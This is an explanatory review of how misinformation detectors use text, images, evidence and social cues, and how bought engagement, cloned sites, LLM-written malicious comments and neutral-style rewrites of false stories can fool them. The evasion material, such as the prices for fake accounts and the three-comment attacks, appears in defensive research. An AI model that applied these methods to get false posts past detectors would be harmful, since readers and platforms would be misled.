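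However, the comparison measures only whether a caption could describe the picture. The false caption about executions might well score highly, because the photograph shows, roughly, prisoners in China.

Detectors can do very well on mismatches that researchers have constructed. In *MiD-VLM*, Prasad and Chakravarthi (2026) adapted a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and reached an F1 of 0.968 on DGM4+, a dataset designed for this task. Some such datasets let detectors use shortcuts. According to *MultiCaption* (2026), 56% of the mismatched examples in COSMOS, a widely used test, contain a negation expression, so a program could do fairly well by looking for one. *NepOOC-M* (2026) found that text alone was often sufficient on its own Nepali-English benchmark, largely because of how the benchmark was built.

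The other approach is to investigate where the photograph came from. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Post*, describe how a system called AgentFact does this:

1. A reverse image search finds similar images and the pages they appear on.
2. A language model sorts the results into near-duplicates, other pictures of the same event, and unrelated images.
3. It discards the unrelated images and compares the text of the remaining pages with the caption.

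A single older copy of a photograph can disprove its caption, because a photograph that was online in 2004 can't show an event from 2020. But finding no older copy doesn't show that the caption is true, since the photograph may never have been online before.

AgentFact correctly rejected the claim about the politicians, but its evidence was poor. It cited a page of stock photographs of death-row inmates and general background on China's anti-corruption campaign, and did not identify the Wenzhou rally.

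RW-Post is also the name of the dataset, which comes from articles by the fact-checking site Snopes. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, different information about 1,268 posts and asked whether each claim was true, false or unproven:

| Information given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text | 30.6% |
| Text and image | 34.5% |
| Text and evidence | 84.5% |
| Text, image and evidence | 83.8% |

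The results for each label imply that about 64% of the claims were false, so always answering "false" would have been more accurate than the model whenever it had no evidence. Given only the text, the model correctly labelled 7.5% of the false claims.

The image added little, possibly because the written evidence already described what it showed, so this result doesn't mean that the images were unimportant. The evidence came from the fact-checkers' own articles, so the 84.5% shows how well the model could do if someone else had already found the right pages. AgentFact had to find its own evidence and reached 57.8%. In tests of an earlier version, removing image search lowered the score by 3.6 percentage points, while removing text search lowered it by 19.7.

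A 2026 competition set a similar task and applied the same evidence requirement as the AVeriTeC competition. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner succeeded on 54.5% of the 352 test claims, compared with 11.4% for the organisers' basic system. Human fact-checkers had used reverse image search on 67% of these claims.

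Such a system can be simple. The one in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Drchal, 2026) came third with one reverse search per image and one query per claim to a model that accepts images. But even the winning system failed on nearly half of the claims, so the F1 of 0.968 on constructed mismatches is a poor guide to how well detectors handle real ones.

### Screenshots of posts

A reader who sees a screenshot of a post has to judge both whether the named person wrote it and whether what it says is true. One fabricated screenshot appeared to show a Florida doctor writing that she would not regret her COVID-19 vaccination even if it killed her. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) reports that she suffered significant online harassment as a result.

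Inspecting the image often won't reveal a fake post, because free online tools can make fakes that look exactly like real posts (Farris and Nelson, 2024, *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution*). A detector may still catch clumsy editing. In an example from *So-Fake* (2025), one part of the system classified an altered post by Mark Zuckerberg as real because the layout and fonts looked normal, but another part flagged a suspicious area, and the final verdict was correct.

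Looking for the original is a more reliable check. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the text in an image into ordinary text, can recover the account name, date and wording. A program can then search the platform, the web, fact-checks and archives for them. Farris and Nelson tested the first part of this process on 75 Twitter screenshots. Their program matched authors, dates and text correctly in about 73% of them, and misread text was the most common cause of error.

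If a detector can find the original post behind a screenshot, it can identify who wrote the post and check the claim itself. If it can't, the screenshot may be fake or the author may have deleted the post. People often take screenshots because they expect the post to be deleted. Zaki and colleagues describe a BBC presenter who wrongly announced the death of Queen Elizabeth II and then deleted the tweet, although genuine screenshots of it were already circulating.

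### Memes with an implied claim

OCR can read the words in the iceberg picture, but they describe little more than an iceberg melting. A claim checker that receives only this text may find nothing to refute, so the detector first has to work out what a reader is supposed to conclude.

A vision-language model can try to infer the claim a post implies. It divides the image into small patches, turns them into vectors and processes them together with the words. A developer can prompt it to state the implied claim as a sentence, such as "Melting ice does not raise sea levels", and then search for evidence about ice on land. The model may infer the wrong claim and refute something the post never implied.

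Some images combine stated and implied claims. One in the AMMeBa survey states that cannabis oil and "vitamin B17" destroy cancer cells and that the US regulator has banned both. It clearly implies that the regulator is hiding a cure, and checking whether the substances are banned would miss that main point. Other memes rely on jokes or events that only some readers know about, so the model may need background information to interpret them.

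Some evidence suggests that current models can do this kind of interpretation. Borenstein and colleagues used a vision-language model to classify how images mislead, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. But users had already identified the posts as misleading, so the model did not have to find them among ordinary jokes, which is harder than explaining how a known falsehood works.

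### Whether social cues can take over

Under Gong and colleagues' rule, social cues should matter more when text is very short or missing. Shahi (2025), in *Multimodal Misinformation Detection Using Early Fusion of Linguistic, Visual, and Social Features*, provides a rough test with 1,529 fact-checked tweets about elections and COVID-19, all of which had both text and an image. The social features included likes, retweets, followers, account age and a score for how much the account resembled a bot. The table shows the best F1 for each combination:

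| Input | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.34 |
| Text | 0.43 |
| Social features | 0.44 |
| Image and social features | 0.48 |
| Text and social features | 0.50 |
| Text and image | 0.54 |
| All three | 0.59 |

The most relevant result for posts with little text is the 49% accuracy from images and social features, which is about the same as guessing. The full collection has 1,273 misinformation tweets and 256 others, but the published scores are consistent with a test set split about evenly between the two. Such a test set could contain at most about 510 tweets, given the size of the smaller group.

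The best model that used text, images and social features had an accuracy of 59%, compared with 56% for the best one that used only text and images. That difference is 15 tweets at most, and the models also differed in design, so it is weak evidence that social features helped. Another model that used all three inputs seems to have given every tweet the same label.

Social cues could still be useful despite these results. Shahi's features did not include comments, which are the best-supported social cue, or each account's record of earlier falsehoods. A reply explaining the difference between floating ice and ice on land would help a detector judge the iceberg post, as would a long record of false climate claims by the same account. The rule is plausible in cases like this, but these experiments do not support it for social cues in general.

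External evidence is a more promising fallback. It raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points in the RW-Post tests, and finding it may require only the image, not a known author or replies. When the text contains little information, a detector should therefore look for evidence about the image and any implied claim before relying on followers or likes.

### When both kinds of cue are missing

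Social cues may be missing when a detector most needs them, as when a post is shared as a screenshot. Zaki and colleagues show a Facebook post containing a screenshot of an Instagram post, which contains a screenshot of a tweet. The Facebook post has an author, date and replies, but they relate to the shared picture rather than the original tweet. Unless the detector finds that tweet, it cannot examine the record of the tweet's author or any replies that may have corrected it.

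A screenshot of a post may show some of the post's social cues, such as its date or number of likes, but because these are part of an image, anyone can edit them or crop them out.

People also use screenshots to avoid adding to a post's engagement. If 10,000 people share a screenshot of a false post to criticise it, none of those shares appears in the original's count. The claim's spread is then divided among many separate images, each of which may look like a new post with few reactions.

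If a new account posts a cropped screenshot with no caption, the factors for text and social cues may both be close to 1, so an estimate that starts at 10% barely changes. A platform that reviews only posts above 20% would not review it. A search for the image or the words in it might raise the estimate, but many other images could contain the same words or layout. Dufour and colleagues note that reverse image search may work less well on images with a lot of text or diagrams than on ordinary photographs.

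### File metadata and Content Credentials

A camera usually records the date, the device and its settings in the image file, and a phone may add the location. This data could quickly disprove a false caption. If the file for the Wenzhou photograph gave a date in 2004, the photograph could not show a recent event. But camera clocks can be wrong, and anyone can change the date with free software.

Content Credentials are harder to falsify. They are a signed record that some cameras, editing programs and AI image generators attach to a file. The record works as follows:

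1. The device or program computes a short code, called a hash, from the image data. Changing the data almost certainly changes the hash.
2. It puts the hash in a record with details of how the image was made or edited.
3. It signs the record with a secret key.
4. A detector uses the matching public key to check the signature, then computes the hash again to see whether the image has changed.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this record for this image, but not that a caption is true. A correctly signed photograph of a real flood can still have a caption that names the wrong city.

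Neither kind of metadata survives reliably. Platforms often remove capture data from uploads, partly so that users don't reveal where they live. Processing can also remove Content Credentials or change the image so that the hash no longer matches. A screenshot is a new file, so it normally contains none of the original's metadata.

Missing metadata is therefore very weak evidence of falsehood. Suppose that 99% of images in false posts and 98% of those in true posts reach a detector without Content Credentials. Their absence multiplies the odds of falsehood by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, which raises a 10% probability of falsehood to about 10.1%. The factor could be larger on a news agency's own site, where nearly every genuine photograph might have Content Credentials.

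Even a signed photograph straight from a camera can be misleading if it shows a screen. The record of when and how the photograph was taken would be correct, but the picture on the screen could be fake.

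## Faked engagement, faked account details and imitated style

Anyone can edit the date in an image file or buy likes, and a detector usually has no basis for discounting this false information. In the first section's invented example, faked approval therefore lowered the estimate for a false post from 25%, based on the text alone, to 6%.

How much harm the fakes do depends on how current the detector's training is. Suppose that 50% of true posts and 10% of false ones attract many approving comments, so that such comments multiply the odds of falsehood by 1/5. The people behind some of the other false posts then start buying approving comments:

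| Share of the other false posts with bought approval | All false posts with approval | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.38 |
| 44% | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 82% | 1.64 |

A detector retrained regularly on recent examples would learn the factor in the last column, and the comments would do no harm on average. In the last row, approval would even be evidence that a post is false. But a detector trained before the buying began still uses 0.2, so it treats bought comments as strong evidence of truth. Retraining is slow because fact-checkers take days to reach a verdict, and buyers can switch to another cue in the meantime.

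### What fake accounts and reactions cost

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to test how platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes its autumn 2025 test. The team published 126 harmless posts from 28 fake accounts and ordered followers, likes, views, shares and comments from commercial sellers. It traced the delivered reactions to 30,011 accounts. On X, €10 bought 156,000 views.

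| Platform | Price of a fake account | Accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 cents | 96% | 70% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 cents | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 cents | 39% | 79% |
| TikTok | 7.2 cents | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| YouTube | 6.7 cents | 55% | 56% |
| X | 1.3 cents | 82% | 43% |
| Instagram | 0.8 cents | 22% | 84% |

(The publication gives both figures for TikTok.)

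The platforms removed an average of 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But removing an account does not always remove its reactions. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place. A detector that uses only the totals would still count reactions from accounts that no longer exist.

Removal after several weeks is also too late to help a detector that judges posts on their first day. Slow delivery gives some protection, since only about 77% of the ordered engagement arrived within 72 hours, compared with 96% a year earlier. These results come from non-political posts, and platforms may react faster to a false video about an election.

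Comments are cheap as well. In a separate test with advertisements, €121 bought 17,442 comments, or about 0.7 cents each. At that price, matching the roughly 800 comments under a typical post in Weibo 16 would cost less than €6. This is a rough estimate because the team received more than three times as many Instagram comments as it had ordered, which lowered the average price.

### Bought views and real views

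Faked engagement does not guarantee a real audience. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) describes false videos about election fraud that circulated on X before the 2024 US election. They used the same format as Operation Overload, a disinformation campaign that imitates news reports. The videos showed signs of fake amplification, but none had reached 7,000 views. At the 2025 price, buying 7,000 views on X would cost about 45 cents.

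DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a far more popular network of YouTube channels about the war in Ukraine, which used artificial presenters, invented headlines and scripts written by language models. In January 2026, one of the network's channels, Expert News, claimed that a Russian attack had fully destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

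DFRLab attributes the network's success to public interest in the war, so many of the views were probably real. The misleading cue was the channel's name, which suggested a news organisation. A detector that screened only for bought views might therefore miss these videos.

Some operators invent a person instead of a broadcaster. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) describes AI-generated women in swimsuits or military fatigues who praised Donald Trump and attacked his rivals before the US midterm elections. Much of this content is opinion, which a detector of false claims is not designed to flag. But if a profile appears to belong to a soldier, readers may be more likely to believe its false claims about the army, and a detector that uses profile descriptions may be less likely to flag them.

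### The meaning of a blue badge

On Twitter, a blue badge showed that the company had checked the account holder's identity. After Twitter became X, anyone could get the badge by paying for a subscription. Samyn and Rossetti (2026) point out in *Renting credibility* that the badge still looked the same after its meaning changed.

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It objected to the design of X's "verified" badge, the poor transparency of its advertising archive, and the barriers to researchers who wanted public data. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission objected to the badge because users could pay for it without any meaningful check by X. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, adds that the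 Commission thought this exposed users to scams, including impersonation.

X appealed in February 2026. It has also changed the badge's label from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). In July the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and X has six months to carry it out. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the EU's board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures.

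The court case continues. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's appeal, and that the Commission said it would defend its decision.

The new label may help readers, but it does not correct a detector trained on old tweets. Vosoughi and colleagues found that people who spread false stories between 2006 and 2017 were less likely to have a badge. A badge was then evidence that the account belonged to a particular, usually prominent, person, but on a new post it is evidence that someone has paid. The detector will therefore misread the accounts of ordinary subscribers, even though they have falsified nothing.

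Samyn and Rossetti, who work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, want X to also change how its algorithm treats the badge. If a subscription brings more visibility, a single payment can affect two social cues, both the badge and the number of people who react.

### Old accounts and copied websites

An account's age is harder to fake than a badge, but operators can buy old accounts, take them over or keep them in reserve. Arab News' *‘Sleeper agent’ bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says* (2024) describes hundreds of apparently pro-Russian bots identified by the American Sunlight Project, a research group. Some were as much as 15 years old, so a detector that treated age as a sign of honesty would have rated them as more trustworthy.

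A stated location is even less reliable, since many platforms let users enter anything. A platform can infer a location from the user's internet connection, but a VPN can make that inference wrong by routing traffic through another country.

Cloned websites imitate an entire publisher. In Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that researchers exposed in 2022, operators copied the design of newspapers such as the Guardian and Bild and published false articles at similar web addresses. A text model that has learned to recognise reliable outlets by their house style, as RoBERTa did in tests by Zhou and colleagues, is especially vulnerable to such copies.

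A detector can tell the clone from the real newspaper by its address, because the clone's operators have to publish at a different domain unless they take over the real one. If it looks up the exact address in a list of rated publishers, it will find no entry and treat the site as unknown. If it goes by the logo or name on the page, it will give a false article the Guardian's rating.

### Misleading comments

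Comments are the social cue with the best evidence behind them, so it matters how well detectors handle fake ones. *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors with fake comments generated by three language models. Some comments distorted facts, some used confused logic and others appealed to emotion. All were meant to make the detector misclassify the article, whether it was true or false.

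The table shows macro F1 on 182 articles from Weibo 16. Always answering "true" would score 0.38.

| Detector | Original comments | Malicious comments | Malicious comments, after defensive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| GenFEND | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| CogniDir | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Two detectors did worse than a program that ignores the article, so the comments pushed them towards the wrong answer instead of just confusing them. This is good evidence that a distorted cue can be worse than an absent one. Mu and colleagues' text model, which used no comments, labelled about 92% of Weibo 16 posts correctly in a random test. The test articles and measures differ, but the gap between this model's score and those of the two detectors is very large.

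Three malicious comments were enough to nearly double the rate of successful attacks on the undefended CogniDir detector, from 14.5% with none to 28.7%, averaged over three datasets. The 14.5% presumably reflects the detector's ordinary mistakes. Emotional comments did the most damage, and comments that distorted facts did the least.

Tong and colleagues defend their detector by training it on malicious comments and adjusting the mixture after each round:

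1. They test the detector separately against each type of comment.
2. They record its accuracy *a* and the typical probability *q* that it gives to the correct answer.
3. They compute a vulnerability score for each type, *s* = −*a* log *q* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *q*), which is high when the detector is often wrong or unsure.
4. In the next round, each type's share of the comments is its value of *s* + 1, divided by the sum of those values for all three types.

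At the start of training, the detector's accuracy was 82% against distorted facts, 69% against confused logic and 59% against emotional comments. If *q* was slightly below accuracy in each case, the formula gives shares of about 31%, 34% and 35%. These shares are nearly equal, so most of the benefit probably comes from training on malicious comments at all rather than from the mix of types. Yet Tong and colleagues report that F1 on Weibo 16 fell from 0.945 to 0.821 when they replaced the vulnerability scores with random numbers, which is a surprisingly large drop for what should be a small change in the mix.

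Another result suggests that the defence might work less well outside the laboratory. On Weibo 20, the trained detector scored 0.947 with malicious comments, slightly more than the 0.936 it had originally scored with real ones. The malicious comments always argued for the wrong verdict, so a detector could learn to predict the opposite, which could explain why they were more useful than real comments. Fake comments outside the laboratory are less consistent, since sellers also deliver generic praise to whoever pays.

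The test may also have been unusually harsh. Tong and colleagues define an attack as adding comments to the real ones, but their description of the test sets suggests that the detector saw only malicious comments. Hundreds of real comments would dilute three fake ones. But most posts have few replies, so a handful of fake comments could easily outnumber the real ones.

### False stories in a reliable style

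Content cues can mislead in the same way. If alarming wording appears in 30% of false posts and 10% of true ones, neutral wording appears in 70% and 90%, so its factor is 70/90, or 0.78. Rewriting an alarming false post in neutral language, without changing its claim, therefore lowers a detector's estimate that the post is false from 25% to about 8%.

Language models have made such rewriting easy, and Llama 3.1 8B often classified Tahmasebi and colleagues' neutral rewrites of false stories as true. *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) found that false health articles in a professional style could mislead both readers and automated detectors.

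If many people rewrite false posts in this way, the style cue loses value. Suppose that half of the alarming false posts become neutral. Alarming wording then appears in 15% of false posts and 10% of true ones, and its factor falls from 3 to 1.5. A detector can learn the new factor to avoid being misled, but this does not restore the information that the style used to carry.

One defence is to teach the detector to ignore style. SheepDog trains on three versions of every article: the original, one in a sober style and one in a sensational style. All three have the same label, so tone alone can't predict the label. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on articles that GPT-4o rewrote to express different emotions. It also tests an extended version, which receives background information about each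 article and learns how much weight to give that information.

| Test articles | SheepDog | With background information |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, original | 88.8% | 90.6% |
| PolitiFact, joyful | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| PolitiFact, angry | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| PolitiFact, sad | 79.9% | 81.1% |
| PolitiFact, happy | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| GossipCop, original | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| GossipCop, rewritten | 74.7% to 76.0% | 75.4% to 76.3% |

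Both methods were stable on celebrity news but lost up to 15 or 17 points on political news. Training on sober and sensational versions therefore does not prepare a detector for every other tone. But the PolitiFact figures are imprecise. SheepDog's scores for "joyful" and "happy" differ by more than four points, or about four of the 90 test articles, even though the two words mean nearly the same thing.

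The background information makes the extended method look better than it would be in practice, because GPT-4o wrote that information from the original article, which a platform receiving a rewritten story does not have. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such information may not be available in real use. They also assume that the rewriting preserved the facts, but they checked this by hand for only some of the articles.

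Checking the claim is a better defence, but a claim checker may mistake a cloned newspaper or a channel like Expert News for independent confirmation. It therefore has to examine the identity of its sources as carefully as it examines the post.

### Whether spread is harder to fake than text

Monti and colleagues argue that propagation is a safer basis for detection than text, because anyone can write a false story that reads like real news. Their paper states one premise, that individual users generally can't control how news spreads. From this it concludes that patterns of spread might be very hard to tamper with. It also offers the conjecture that attacks on graph-based detectors would be difficult in practice, but leaves the test to future research. The argument becomes complete with two further premises:

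1. Individuals cannot control how a story spreads.
2. Faking its spread would therefore take many accounts.
3. Those accounts cost money, whereas rewriting a text costs almost nothing.

The first premise is true of real people, since whoever amplified the election videos on X could not make the public watch them. But a detector uses records of views and shares, and one person can pay to change those with a credit card or cryptocurrency. In the NATO centre's test, sellers delivered 16,025 shares. The premise is most convincing for cues that depend on who shared a story, because a buyer cannot order shares from a thousand people with long records of accuracy.

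The second premise holds for large numbers. In the NATO centre's test, delivering roughly 100,000 fake reactions took about 30,000 accounts. But the buyer did not have to create or manage them, because the sellers already had them and rented them out to many customers. The premise is much weaker for comments. The *CogniDir* results suggest that three well-written comments can be enough to change some verdicts, and one person could post those from three accounts.

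The third premise is true, but the sums are too small to stop anyone with a serious purpose. A thousand fake accounts cost €8 on Instagram, €13 on X and €715 on VKontakte, while having a cheap language model rewrite an article may well cost less than one cent. Faking spread therefore costs roughly a thousand or more times as much as faking style. VKontakte's price suggests that platforms can raise the cost considerably, though Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues can't say why the price there changed.

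Later research that Tong and colleagues cite also shows that coordinated accounts can reverse the classifications made by graph-based detectors. The conjecture was reasonable in 2019 but is now too optimistic.

Comparing individual cues is more useful than comparing social cues with text. Views, likes and a neutral style are very easy to fake. A badge requires a paid subscription. An old account takes years to build or costs more to buy than a new one, and a long record of accurate posts is harder still to get, unless someone steals the account. Rewriting a false claim cannot create independent evidence for it, although fake sites can imitate such evidence. The hardest cues to fake are therefore long records, which are social cues, and independent evidence, which a reader finds by starting from the content.

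### Traces of coordination

The best argument for social cues is that faked engagement follows different patterns from real engagement. Accounts used to fake engagement for the same customers react to the same posts, often at the same time, and a detector can look for this. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend examining timing, links between accounts and whole conversations instead of single posts.

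Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, applies this idea to text written by AI. The study, which appeared in *PLOS ONE* in November 2026, has four stages:

1. GPT writes artificial messages, and Grimme inserts them into real streams of social media posts.
2. Several programs try to recognise the artificial messages. RoBERTa does this best.
3. The method groups RoBERTa's results by time, user and topic, to find places where suspicious messages cluster.
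4. Grimme tests the method on simulated campaigns and then applies it to posts about the 2024 US presidential election.

Grouping messages helps because it can compensate for errors on single ones. Suppose a program flags 80% of AI-written messages and 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 10% of the messages on an ordinary topic, the program will flag about two or three out of 20. If AI wrote 80% of the messages in a campaign, it will flag about 13 out of 20. The difference between the groups is clear even though any single flag may be wrong.

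This works only if the program's errors are independent. If it mistakes the formal style of a press release for AI writing, it will flag everyone who quotes that press release, and an ordinary news event will look like a campaign.

The method recovered clear patterns from the simulated campaigns. In the election data, Grimme found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. The simulation is the stronger test because the correct answers are known, but GPT wrote its messages for the experiment. Nobody knows which election posts came from AI, so part of the increase could come from detection errors or from ordinary people who used a chatbot to improve their writing. The study looks for artificial campaigns, which may promote true claims as well as false ones.

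Companies already sell this kind of analysis. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports on a study by one such company, Cyabra, of Georgia's election for governor. At times, including the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts that Cyabra classified as inauthentic. That figure is a peak, so the average was presumably lower. Hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another, but viewers reacting to a televised debate also do this. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts.

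Operators can also adapt. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues warn that detection becomes less likely when fake accounts use AI to join real conversations and divide their activity into small, scattered actions. They interpret the slower delivery of bought engagement as a sign of better platform defences, but it could also make a sudden burst harder to spot. Spreading out the activity takes longer, though, and the post may have lost most of its audience by the time the operator finishes.

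Even clear evidence of coordination does not show that a post is false, since fans and activists coordinate openly. The bots in the NATO centre's test mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, but some followed ABP Live, an ordinary Indian news channel. If 10% of posts were false, and 6% of false posts and 2% of true ones had bought engagement, finding bought engagement would raise the probability that a post is false from 10% to 25%. That might justify a human review, but not automatic removal.

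If a detector counted bought reactions as evidence that a post is false, someone could spend a few euros on obvious bots for a rival's accurate report and get it suppressed. An attacker has much less to gain if the detector ignores the bought reactions and judges the post by its remaining cues.

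## Combining the cues, and what happens when they disagree

A detector can ignore a faked cue only if it still works without that cue, which depends on how its developer combined the cues.

### A switch between text and likes

*Automatic Online Fake News Detection Combining Content and Social Signals* (Della Vedova, Tacchini and colleagues, 2018) tested one of the simplest combinations, which chooses a classifier by how many likes a post has. If the post has fewer likes than a set threshold, the program uses a text classifier based on word counts. Otherwise it uses a social classifier based on who liked the post.

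The classifiers were tested on 15,500 posts from 32 Italian Facebook pages. When trained on a tenth of the posts, the text classifier was right 93.7% of the time and the better of two social classifiers 96.6%. Switching from the text classifier to the social one once a post had three likes raised accuracy to 99.1%.

Most of that gain came from posts that nobody had liked. Using the text classifier for only those posts raised accuracy from 96.6% to 98.9%, and using it for posts with one like as well raised accuracy to 99.3%, the best result. This supports using content when social cues are absent, but it only weakly supports ignoring sparse cues, because the social classifier did better once a post had two likes. With only about 15 training posts, the best threshold rose to five likes.

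Each page was either a conspiracy page or a science page, and the classifiers were trained and tested on posts from the same pages. The social classifier may therefore have learned to recognise each page's fans. In a harder test, a chatbot classified 230 new posts, 180 of them fake. It was right 81.7% of the time, while always answering "fake" would have been right 78.3% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that it caught 153 of the fake posts and wrongly flagged 15 of the 50 real ones.

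A switch also discards one cue entirely at the threshold, so one more like can reverse the verdict on a post whose text has not changed. If the program counts every like, a poster can turn off the text classifier by buying three likes.

### Averaging two scores

A developer can instead run both classifiers and average their scores, or use one score alone if the other is missing. The post from the first section has a starting estimate of 10%, a text factor of 3 and a social factor of 5. Its text alone gives an estimate of 25%, and its social cues alone give odds of 5 to 9, or 36%.

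| Social cues | Switch | Average | Factors multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plentiful and honest | 36% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Plentiful and faked | 2% | 14% | 6% |

When neither cue is faked, the text and the reactions both suggest that the post is false, so together they should be stronger evidence than either alone. Averaging the two scores can't reflect this, because an average never exceeds the higher score. Averaging does limit the effect of faked cues, but a post scored at 14% would still go unreviewed on a platform that reviews posts above 20%.

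### Training one model on all the cues

A joint model receives the text and the social cues together, so it can learn how much they overlap, but it can also neglect one of them. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin et al., 2022) proves that this happens in a common type of network on a simplified kind of data. The inputs compete during training, and the network learns to use only some of them. It may then do worse than a network trained on the best single input. *SiMO* (2026) reports such a case in object detection, where a model trained on several sensors did worse than one that used only laser scans.

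On Weibo, Mu and colleagues found that comments alone did about as well as comments and text together on later rumours. A joint model could therefore easily score highly there while learning very little from the text, and it would then do badly on a new post without comments.

The usual remedy is to hide cues at random during training:

1. For some training posts, the program replaces the social cues with a marker that means "missing".
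2. For others, it hides the text.
3. The model predicts the label from whatever is left and receives the usual penalty for errors.

Because either cue may disappear, the model has to learn from both. *Towards Robust and Realible Multimodal Misinformation Recognition with Incomplete Modality* (2025) tested a related method on Weibo posts after removing half the texts and half the images. Training designed for missing inputs raised accuracy by up to 4%. *Dual-Stream Cross-Modal Representation Learning via Residual Semantic Decorrelation* (2025) changed the model's structure instead. When the researchers blanked out one input half the time, this model lost 2.9 points of ROC AUC, compared with 4.7 for a model that combined its inputs at the end. Neither test removed the social cues from a misinformation detector, so the evidence for that case is indirect.

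Randomly hiding cues during training makes missing cues equally common among true and false posts, so the model learns that a missing cue doesn't help tell them apart. That is correct when a platform withholds data for every post, but if false posts come disproportionately from accounts without a history, the lack of a history is evidence that the model should use.

### Weights that change from post to post

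A model can also calculate separate weights for each post. *MTPareto* (2025) weights comments and publisher profiles this way in a detector of fake news videos, because their importance varies from video to video. *MM-FusionNet* (2025) weights text and images, and gave the image significantly more weight in about a quarter of its test items. *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection* (2025) sends each item to one of four small networks, depending on how its text and image interact.

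Such weights work well for sparse cues, since a model can learn to give 200 replies more weight than two. They help much less with distorted cues, because a model trained on data without bought replies will not have learned to give 200 of them a low weight.

### Declining to answer

All these methods produce a verdict even when the evidence is poor. According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a detector that may decline to answer should be measured by both its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases.

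Suppose a detector makes 100 errors on 1,000 posts, and 60 of them fall among the 200 posts whose cues conflict. If it leaves those 200 unclassified, its coverage is 80% and its error rate drops from 10% to 5%. But reviewers still have to judge the other 200. If they get 10% of them wrong, the total falls to 60 errors, but if they get 35% wrong, it rises to 110, which is more than the 100 errors the detector made when it classified every post.

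The detector should also record why it declined. A probability of 50% can mean that there is no evidence or that there is strong evidence on both sides. Dempster's rule, a classical method for combining evidence, tries to separate the two by letting each source assign part of its belief to "don't know". Say that the text puts 90% on "false" and the social cues put 90% on "true", with 10% on "don't know" in each case. Multiplying gives

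- false: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- true: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- don't know: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- contradiction: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The classical rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest to about 47% for each of the two opposing answers and 5% for "don't know". That last figure is down from 10%, even though the two sources contradict each other. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a method for combining retrieved documents, has a setting that moves the contradiction to "don't know" instead, which gives 9%, 9% and 82%. A "don't know" of 82% is a much better reason to call a reviewer than one of 5%.

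Not every disagreement should make a detector abstain. In *SAFE-MR* (2026), a rumour detector for posts with images, people judge whether the supplied evidence is enough for a decision. A contradiction from an unreliable or copied source need not make the detector abstain. Without this exception, anyone could stop a detector from flagging a false post by buying enough approving comments to create a conflict.

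### An estimate of spread made from text

Some developers try to fill in a missing social cue instead. When a dataset has no likes or shares, *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2026) estimates in two ways how readily a health post will spread.

One is a fixed formula, the Cognitive Propagation Score:

score = 0.2 × reading grade + 0.4 × adjectives + 0.4 × (sentiment + adjectives + punctuation marks + characters) / 4

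A neutral post of 200 characters with a reading grade of 10, five adjectives and four punctuation marks scores 2 + 2 + 20.9 = 24.9, and 20 of those points come from its length. The formula therefore mostly ranks posts by length. The highest score in one collection was 1,258. A post of roughly 10,000 characters would explain that score more simply than the exceptionally strong combination of cues to which the paper attributes it.

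The other estimate comes from a simple classifier, trained on mpox posts with known engagement to recognise the most popular tenth from nine features of their text. Sikosana and colleagues applied it unchanged to two COVID-19 collections without engagement data, then trained their main model to predict its scores. On one collection, the main model's ranking matched those scores almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.995). On the other, the correlation was 0.23 and the model identified none of the posts with "viral" scores. Even the high correlation shows only that the main model could reproduce the classifier's calculation from the same text, because the posts' actual spread is unknown.

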